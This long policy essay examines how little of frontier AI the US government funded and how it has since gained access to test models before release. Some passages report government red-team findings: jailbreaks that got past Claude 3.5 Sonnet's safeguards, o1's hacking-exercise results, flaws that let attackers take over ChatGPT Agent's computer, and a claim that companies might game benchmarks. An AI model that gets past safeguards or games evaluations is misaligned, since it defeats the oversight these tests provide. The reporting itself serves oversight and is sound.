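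The cost of the work then rose beyond what universities could pay. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives estimates of the computation used to train AI models, made by the research group Epoch AI. Training AlexNet took about 470 petaFLOP, where one petaFLOP is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations. Google's original transformer took about 7,400 in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 38 billion in 2024, some 80 million times as much as AlexNet. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would each cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

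### Who makes the models

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models it considers notable because they advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were widely cited. Companies were involved in all 61 models listed for 2024. They made 55 by themselves, five with universities and one with a government body. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models, including 87 from companies (19 of them from OpenAI), five from companies and universities together, one from a university and two from other sources.

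These counts cover the whole world, and they change as Epoch AI adds models to its list. By February 2026 it had raised its total for 2024 from 61 to 98. Early counts probably favour companies, because their products attract attention at once, while academic work often takes years to do so. That may partly explain why Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows the companies' share rising from 60 per cent in 2023 to nearly 90 per cent in 2024. According to the same page, universities still produced more of the most highly cited research than any other kind of institution. But no plausible correction to the counts would put governments near the top.

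We need to look at budgets to test the officials' claim about who paid for the models, because the list only records who made them.

### Comparing the spending

The best year for a comparison is 2025, the latest for which the federal figure is based on money that Congress had approved. The federal figure comes from NITRD (2026), the programme that coordinates federal computing research and reports on it to Congress. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies put an estimated $2,357 million into research mainly about AI and another $1,834 million into the AI portions of other work, such as robotics, cybersecurity and the analysis of medical data. The total was about $4.2 billion.

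Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported this from figures the *Financial Times* compiled just after the companies' first-quarter 2026 earnings.

The federal government spent $4.19 billion on AI research, while four companies spent $410 billion on capital goods, or about $98 for every federal dollar.

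But these are different kinds of spending. The companies' total is worldwide capital spending, which pays for things that last, mainly data centres and their chips. It includes computers for ordinary cloud services and, at Amazon, warehouses. It leaves out most of the salaries of the companies' AI researchers and everything OpenAI and Anthropic spend, although both rent computing from these firms. Federal spending pays largely for people, through grants to universities and the work of government laboratories. The federal figure includes the Defense Department and DARPA but has no entry for the National Security Agency or IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

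Even if only a tenth of the companies' capital spending were related to frontier AI, it would still be nearly ten times the federal figure. The gap is wider if we compare the companies' spending with federal spending on computing instead. NITRD has a separate category for high-capability computing, which covers the machines that agencies buy and run for weather forecasting, physics and other science, along with their software. The category totaled $1.9 billion in 2025, less than half of one per cent of what the four companies spent.

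Another count of public money gives a similar answer. Stanford HAI searched federal records for AI-related grants and contracts and found about $5.9 billion for 2024, compared with NITRD's $3.9 billion. Contracts and similar agreements, which can cover AI products as well as research, make up only about $0.8 billion of Stanford HAI's total. The other $5.1 billion or so is grants, so the two counts must also differ in which grants they include or how they date the money. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* compares $20.4 billion of public money over the twelve years to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025 alone. Comparing twelve years with one makes the public effort look larger than it was. The 2024 awards equal about 2 per cent of private investment in 2025.

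Little of the federal money was for frontier models. The largest share in NITRD's 2025 figures, about $1.3 billion, went to the National Institutes of Health, and most of that funds the AI part of medical research projects that are not mainly about AI. The NSF's share was about $0.9 billion, and the Defense Department's, including DARPA, was slightly less. The NSF also leads a network of university centres, the National AI Research Institutes, which received $69 million from all their federal sponsors in 2024, according to NITRD.

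The Congressional Research Service put all federal research and development funding for 2025 at $192.2 billion, so AI received about 2 per cent of it. Even the full sum, which covers everything from cancer to fighter aircraft, is less than half of the four companies' capital spending.

The gap is probably growing. For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $2.8 billion of AI research by NITRD's count, a third less than the 2025 estimate. This is hard to reconcile with Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), which reported at the time that the White House wanted to cut the NSF by 55.8 per cent but hold funding for AI and quantum initiatives level. By NITRD's count, the request would have cut the NSF's AI research from about $890 million to $517 million. NITRD attributes the drop partly to agencies' tendency to spend more in favoured fields than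 they first request, and partly to a search for savings. Congress does not have to follow the request, but even if it kept AI research at the 2025 level, the federal total would equal only about 0.6 per cent of the $725 billion the companies planned to spend.

The White House seems more willing to pay for computers than for general research. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the White House's April 2026 budget proposal included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers but would cut research outside defence by 10 per cent.

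### Help that is not in the research budget

Governments can do a lot for an industry without paying for its research. Chip subsidies are the largest example with a known dollar amount. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided what Sullivan called "tens of billions of dollars in incentives" for making advanced chips in the United States. The subsidies help AI companies only indirectly, because the money goes to chip makers, which also supply car and phone companies. They also came too late to explain the American lead in AI. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and its new American operation started only in 2025.

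Export controls cost the Treasury very little. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions hold back American developers' main foreign rivals, though American chip designers also lose some sales. Nobody can sensibly put a dollar value on the benefit, because it depends on what Chinese companies would have built with the chips.

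Immigration rules may have mattered more than either, because so many of the people who built American AI came from other countries. Biden told agencies in his memorandum to speed up visas for people working on emerging technologies, and Sullivan wanted Congress to offer more green cards to science graduates. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year.

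Many of those researchers trained in university departments that depend on federal grants. Grants for subjects such as statistics or neuroscience are rarely counted as AI spending. The government has also tried to sustain university AI research now that companies have most of the computers. In January 2024 it opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lends computing power and data to researchers who cannot afford their own. Kyle Miller, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected the scheme to help with questions that industry neglects, but it was unclear when it would grow beyond a pilot.

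The federal government also buys AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched for new federal contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions and found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, almost all of it at the Defense Department. Agencies may never spend that much, and the keyword search includes projects in which AI is a minor part and misses those that describe AI in other terms. The $7.2 billion committed over those two and a half years is small compared with the companies' own spending.

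Two presidential orders in 2025 added other kinds of help. In January, Biden told agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres and speed up their permits. In July, Trump offered government finance and diplomatic support to companies selling complete packages of American AI abroad. Tax law probably matters more than either order. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. This only postpones their tax, but the delay is valuable when they are buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

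These forms of help cannot be combined into a single figure, and adding them up would count some dollars twice. They give some support to the AI Now Institute's charge that Washington has been the "chief enabler" of the leading companies. On the evidence here, it has enabled them far more through its rules than through its spending on AI.

### Outside government in what sense?

The officials' complaint could be about funding, decisions or knowledge. If it is about funding, they are mostly right about the last decade but mostly wrong about earlier decades.

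A government's control over a technology can be greater or smaller than its share of the funding. Vivek Chilukuri contrasted frontier AI with two older arrangements in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on Biden's memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, a few government laboratories led the research. In the defence industry, private firms design the weapons, but the government is ultimately the customer that matters. By contrast, several companies develop frontier AI with their own money, largely govern themselves, and sell mostly to other private companies and to foreign governments. They make, in Chilukuri's words, "the overwhelming share of decisions concerning investment, technology development, and governance".

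I think this describes the situation better than the officials' remarks about funding do. An AI company with millions of private customers can turn the government down, whereas an aircraft maker that loses the Pentagon's business may have to close a factory. Chilukuri's word "overwhelming" still allows for some government influence. Washington decides where companies may sell advanced chips and can speed up or hold back a data centre, but it did not choose which models the companies trained or when they released them. Chilukuri proposed a "new model of cogovernance", in which the government and the leading companies would share information and responsibility. Sullivan said much the same to Axios three months later.

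Developers began withholding technical knowledge after the funding of AI had already moved beyond the government's reach. Google's researchers published the transformer openly in 2017, and in 2020 about as many notable models were released with their training code as without it. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, and only four had fully open code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data or the length of training. University scientists can't see these details either, so even excellent academic advisers would not be able to tell a government what they are.

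Emelia Probasco, also writing for CSET, observed that technology companies know far more than the government about AI, but the government knows more about the foreign spies and terrorists who might steal or misuse it. Biden drew on that knowledge in his memorandum, which told agencies to pass threat information to AI developers.

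## What does a government lose when it does not fund a technology?

A government that pays for a technology usually knows more about it, has more say in its design and can keep it secret more easily. Funding does not guarantee these advantages, and governments can gain them in other ways. On The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan complained that the government lacked the understanding of AI and the influence over it that funding would have brought. When Klein asked about the security of AI laboratories, Buchanan added that frontier AI had developed without "the kind of government imprimatur of security requirements" that a public project has. He did not explain how funding would have produced the understanding, the influence or the security requirements.

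### What the money buys

Under a defence contract, an agency assigns a programme manager to follow the work. The manager attends design reviews, reads the contractor's technical and cost reports, and can ask why a test failed. DARPA recruits many of its managers from universities and companies for a few years at a time, so they tend to know the field well enough to judge the answers. A manager who oversees several competing teams also learns which approaches failed, something companies seldom publish.

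The contract also determines what the government may do with the results. If the Defense Department pays the full cost of developing a component, its standard terms give it unlimited rights to the technical data, so it can give the drawings to another manufacturer. When it buys a commercial product, it usually gets only the documents other customers get.

Officials shape a technology they fund mainly by writing its specification. They also pay in stages, which lets them change or cancel the work at each review. A promise to buy the finished product can matter more than research money, as it did when the Air Force ordered integrated circuits for Minuteman II.

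Grants give officials much less control. A university scientist with a federal grant files a yearly report and otherwise decides how to do the research. In 1985 President Reagan directed that federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that agencies should classify whatever had to be secret. This helps explain why public money for cryptography gave the NSA so little control over it. The professors had grants, which gave the government no right to suppress their work.

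Funding also affects the government's legal power to keep a technology secret. The executive order that governs classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so it ordinarily does not cover a discovery that a company makes with its own money. By contrast, a firm that takes on classified work needs a government clearance for its premises, and its staff need personal clearances, which involve checks on their finances and foreign contacts. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must also report computer break-ins to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

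Nuclear weapons are an exception that complicates the officials' argument. Congress created a category called restricted data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The category covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has released the information. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law applies to it from the moment it exists, no matter who thought of it or paid for the work. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. The strictest secrecy in American technology therefore comes from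 a statute and does not depend on public funding.

### GPS and GPT-4

The history of GPS, one of Buchanan's better examples, shows how much a government can know and decide about a technology it funds. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, is a useful comparison.

The Navy had been using satellites to guide its submarines since 1964. By the early 1970s, it and the Air Force had rival plans for a better system. The Naval Research Laboratory was working on accurate clocks in orbit, while the Air Force had developed a new kind of signal with the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that it paid for engineering advice. In 1973 a joint office under an Air Force colonel, Bradford Parkinson, combined the two approaches, and the Pentagon approved the result that December. The government's own employees and advisers had done much of the design, so it hardly needed a contractor to explain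 the system.

OpenAI's staff chose the design, training data and amount of computing power for GPT-4, which the company finished training in August 2022. Officials could read the published research behind the model, including Google's transformer paper, but no agency had a contract that entitled it to follow OpenAI's work on the model.

Rockwell built the first GPS satellites to the joint office's specification, and the Air Force launched one in February 1978. Officials then cut the planned constellation from 24 satellites to 18 to save money, and later went back to 24. By contrast, OpenAI itself decided when to release GPT-4. It spent about six months testing the model and trying to make it safer, and it chose the more than 50 outside experts who helped.

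The government continued to decide who could use GPS and how accurate their signal would be. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised civil aircraft free use of GPS once it was ready. The military reserved an encrypted signal for itself and, from 1990, deliberately made the open signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in 2000. With GPT-4, OpenAI decided who could use the model, at what price, and how to protect its weights. It left the model's size, hardware and training data out of its technical report, citing competition and safety.

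Even with GPS, the government's control had limits. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had too few military receivers and bought thousands of commercial ones. The Pentagon then had to switch off the error it deliberately added to the civilian signal so that its own soldiers could navigate. The Coast Guard later broadcast corrections that removed most of the error for ships.

GPS is also an easy case for Buchanan because the government had no rival funders. In 1973 hardly any company would have paid for two dozen satellites whose signal anyone could use for free. Companies were eager to pay for language models, so to control GPT-4 by funding it, the government would have had to hire OpenAI before Microsoft invested in it, or offer better terms than Microsoft did.

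### The security of AI companies

Buchanan worried about the theft of both AI models and the knowledge of how to train them. A spy who copies a model's weights has the whole model and needs only suitable chips to run it. Training methods are harder to guard because researchers carry them in their heads. Buchanan told Klein that AI researchers at the right San Francisco house party would not hand over the model but would talk to some extent about their methods, which have "tremendous value". They would risk a lawsuit or dismissal, whereas an engineer who talked this way about a classified missile could go to prison. California also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, so employees can take methods with them to competitors. That is bad for secrecy, but it is probably one reason the industry advances so quickly.

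In section 3.2 of his memorandum, Biden wrote that other states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI advances for their own security, and listed their usual methods as research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking. He gave the NSC staff and the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review U.S. intelligence priorities so that the agencies would get better at spotting threats to AI developers and chip makers. He gave the intelligence director 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them.

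Section 3.2 also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for things, such as model weights, that would make it much cheaper for others to recreate or use a powerful system. Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, to consider whether a deal would give the buyer access to these artifacts or to training methods. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw this as a way to ban harmful transactions. This was the closest section 3.2 came to compelling companies, and it affected a company only if a foreign investor sought a deal with it.

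The government also offered to help AI developers with security. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that threats to the AI sector would become "a top-tier intelligence priority", with more money and people, and that agencies would give developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that there was little sense in spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on models that China could steal cheaply. CSIS doubted that the industry was ready. In 2022, criminals without state backing broke into Nvidia and stole chip designs, source code and the passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

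Biden's officials had almost no time to carry this out. The 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, and the 180-day deadline fell in April. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 but kept the idea of voluntary help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The help could include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly teams attack a system to find its weaknesses, assistance with vetting staff, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. AI companies could therefore get some of the protection that defence contractors receive without accepting the same obligations.

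Most discussion of the companies' own security uses a scale introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five levels of protection. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and many disloyal employees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers.

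In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But other estimates are consistent with it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3. None of these is a published audit, so Anthropic's own account is stronger evidence. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that the company admitted in August 2026 that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. It thought no other leading developer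 had reached the necessary level either.

Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official who has studied the two companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the companies' research. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to put this off. A weapons laboratory faces less of that pressure because its customer also demands the security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

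AI labs have begun to copy some government security practices. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, which has hired from the CIA and put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company wrote that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try.

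The best-documented recent theft was by an insider, Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the House intelligence committee, Feith says Ding stole over 2,000 pages of Google's internal AI documents while quietly setting up his own company in China. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files were mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and did not include a finished model.

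OpenAI suffered a less serious theft in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The *New York Times* reported the following year that OpenAI's executives had told staff but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a defence contractor with sensitive government information on the system would have had to report the break-in to the Pentagon and let it make that judgement.

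Chinese companies can also copy a lot without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Trump's officials have called the practice "stealing", but Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi, a strong Chinese model, came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. Security clearances would not prevent distillation, because AI companies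 sell their models' answers to the public, and a government laboratory would have the same problem unless it had no customers.

### Spies, networks and inspectors

The Manhattan Project had public money, guarded sites and vetted staff, but Soviet spies still got in. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was reliable. In 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of it.

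In Buchanan's defense, he spoke of security requirements and never claimed that they always work. The spies are often credited with saving the Soviet Union only a year or two, since even with Fuchs's description of the bomb, it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. But someone who steals an AI model's weights can skip almost all the equivalent work, so AI companies need better security than Los Alamos had, and by their own account they do not have it.

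The internet is harder for Buchanan to explain, because the government funded it and later had little power over it. The funding did bring control for a time. On 1 January 1983 the Pentagon made every computer on the ARPAnet switch to the communication rules that the internet still uses, and the National Science Foundation later barred purely commercial traffic from the national network it ran. The foundation handed the network's traffic over to private carriers in 1995. The government arguably gave up that power by choice, but it had already failed to get the rules it preferred adopted. From 1990 federal agencies were supposed to buy equipment that followed a different set of rules, known as OSI, which most governments then favoured. Users largely ignored OSI and stayed with the rules that the Pentagon had funded years earlier. By then private buyers mattered more than federal ones, and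 having funded the original research did not help the government get OSI adopted.

Governments also learn a great deal about technologies they have not funded. The Food and Drug Administration does not fund most new medicines, but a company that wants to sell one must give the agency the results of every relevant trial, often including data on individual patients. The agency's reviewers may end up knowing more about the drug than most of the scientists who worked on it. Biden's officials got some information in the same way when they required the leading AI companies to share their safety-test results, which Buchanan called the closest they came to regulation. Officials can also learn about models by testing them directly. Buying models gives officials some influence too. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*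 (Nguyen and Horowitz) that contracts are now how Washington tries to manage a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

So the third premise is true only if it means that funding helps a government gain understanding, influence and secrecy. Funding is neither sufficient nor necessary for them. It helps most at the beginning, because a programme manager hears about a new design while it is still a sketch. A drug reviewer or a model tester usually sees a nearly finished product, after the company has spent its money and made the main decisions. Funding also gives officials a role without a new law, whereas Congress took decades to build up the Food and Drug Administration's powers, often acting after a scandal.

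When a government does not fund a technology, it loses most in security, because the ordinary classification rules do not cover a company's private work. But Congress has overcome this problem before. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to employ armed guards who can hold off an attack of a size it specifies. The commission stages mock raids to check that they can. Neither Biden's memorandum nor Trump's gave any agency comparable power over AI laboratories.

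## How did the government get to examine models it did not build?

The government got access mostly by asking for it. Between 2023 and 2026, the Biden and Trump administrations persuaded AI companies to let officials test new models before release. For about a year, Biden's officials could also require companies to report on the largest models they were training, but President Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. By the summer of 2026, Trump's own officials wanted more than Biden's had asked for, and according to several reports, they were influencing which customers could use a new model first.

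### Promises and a reporting duty

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for risks such as helping people hack or make biological weapons. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to share information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies joined in September. But the companies could choose the outside experts, and none promised to give a federal agency an unreleased model.

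Biden added a legal duty that October. In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a chemical weapon. Until the department settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the following year, was trained with a little over a third of 10²⁶ operations.

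Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Anyone who owned a computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report it too. A cluster running at that theoretical speed would reach the training threshold in less than twelve days.

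The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry and demand information from it for national defence. The Commerce Department had used the power to demand information mostly to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Republican critics thought Biden was stretching the law by asking for continuing reports on commercial software, but no court ruled on the question.

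The reporting duty gave officials information about models but no access to them. Companies had to report the results of tests they ran, but the duty did not require them to run any. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

### The testing agreements and section 3.3

The government got access through the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department set up in late 2023 inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. On 29 August 2024, AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would let AISI examine major new models before and after release, and AISI would work with the UK AI Security Institute to suggest safety improvements. AISI announced no similar agreement with Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI before Biden left office.

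The memorandum followed two months later. An official on the White House call described it as "a formal charter" for AISI, which would be the "primary port of call" for American developers. Congress had never passed a law establishing AISI, so a presidential charter was the strongest backing Biden could give it, although any later president could withdraw it.

In section 3.3, Biden divided the testing among several agencies, according to what each knew:

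| Office | What it was to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test at least two frontier models before release for help with hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and harmful behaviour without human direction | 22 April 2025 |
| NSA | Build the capability for rapid classified tests of how far models could assist cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to build a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks, then complete a first evaluation | 21 February 2025 for the capability, 22 April 2025 for the evaluation |
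| Energy and Homeland Security Departments, with AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks | 22 May 2025 |

All these dates fell after Biden left office. AISI's two tests were also "subject to private sector cooperation", so AISI would miss its target if companies refused. The Energy Department had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, but no company had to hand one over. If a test showed that a model could seriously harm the public, AISI was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but it had no power to delay a release.

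The division of work made good sense for nuclear risks because a tester has to know weapon designs, which are secret by law, to tell whether a model gives them away. The Energy Department has people who are allowed to see those designs, but an AI company ordinarily does not. Biden told the department to test models in their existing form and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out hidden abilities. In August 2025, Anthropic said it had worked with the department's nuclear weapons agency to build a filter that separated dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

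### What the first tests found

AISI and its British counterpart published the results of two joint tests before January 2025. The first test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024, two days before the memorandum. The American testers tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. In most cases the prompts got past the tested version's built-in safeguards, and the model answered requests it should have refused.

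In the second test, AISI gave OpenAI's o1 40 publicly available hacking exercises. The model, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. It solved three cryptography exercises that no other model had completed.

These results partly address Buchanan's complaint that the government lacked an understanding of AI by default. Within months of signing the agreements, a small office that had paid for none of the research could measure how much better a new model was at hacking than its predecessors. But the office had limited time with each model, and the institutes called their findings preliminary. They published both reports about two to four weeks after the companies released the models. Such tests also show only how a model behaves, and reveal little about how the company trained it or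 what it planned to build next. Biden's reporting duty was meant to supply some of that information.

### From AISI to CAISI

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. He left Biden's memorandum in force until June 2026.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new name dropped the word "safety", but much of the work continued. CAISI remained the industry's main contact in the government, kept making voluntary agreements, and kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

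CAISI's best-documented success that year involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser and other tools for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws that a skilled attacker could combine to take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

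On 5 May 2026, according to the accounting and consulting firm EY, CAISI announced further voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to frontier models before release. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting every new model, and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release.

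The mood changed in large part because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company said could find security holes that had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the White House reportedly opposed a plan to widen that group, and Anthropic was investigating whether members of a private online forum already had access. The article also mentions critics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating what the model could do, and government testing was one way to check.

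### The order of June 2026

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, after his administration shelved an earlier draft. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say officials had considered a 90-day review period and cut it to 30 days.

In section 3, Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The companies and the government would also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to strengthen their defences.

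JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* and other news reports place the 30 days before public release. The order places them before the company's planned release to its other trusted partners, which may be earlier. JURIST also reports that Trump's officials contrasted the order with a "top-down approach" under Biden. That description fits Biden's reporting requirement, but his model tests were as voluntary as Trump's.

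Trump changed more about who did the testing. Biden had made AISI the main point of contact, with the intelligence agencies in a supporting role. Under Trump's June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and NIST, which houses CAISI, is among the bodies to be consulted. A company could work out whether it had passed Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Trump's test is secret and the government shares its assessments "as appropriate".

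There are good arguments for Trump's kind of threshold. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing. Secrecy may also make the test harder to cheat. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that AI companies might "game" official benchmarks to escape regulation. That is much easier if they know the questions. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA is measuring the right things and treating competitors alike.

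Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. This is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can use as any customer can, but the agency needs the developer's help to assess a model before release.

Officials showed the finished framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Sources who had heard about the meetings described it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who used it. A mix of administration officials would review the model, rather than one agency.

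Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so that reviewers would not test an early version that the company then changed. This timing leaves little time to fix a serious flaw and gives the company a strong commercial reason to argue that the flaw is minor.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that this exempts the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme would probably never have obtained those models before release, but officials can download and test them afterward without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The exemption matters more for open models from American developers, because nobody can recall a model's weights after people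 have copied them.

Smaller companies had a different complaint. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group would know the framework's details. A start-up could therefore build a model without knowing whether the government would want to examine it.

### Who chose the first users?

In June, as OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, the Trump administration asked it to start with a limited group, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", a phrase reported by The Information and repeated in a CNN article carried by the television station KEYT. He added that this was "not our preferred long term model".

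OpenAI's public statement was milder, since it mentioned only telling the government who the customers were, not asking permission for each one. In a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI said it was beginning with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But Altman posted that the launch was limited "at the request of the US government", and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The think tank argues that this made government approval a normal step in releasing a frontier model.

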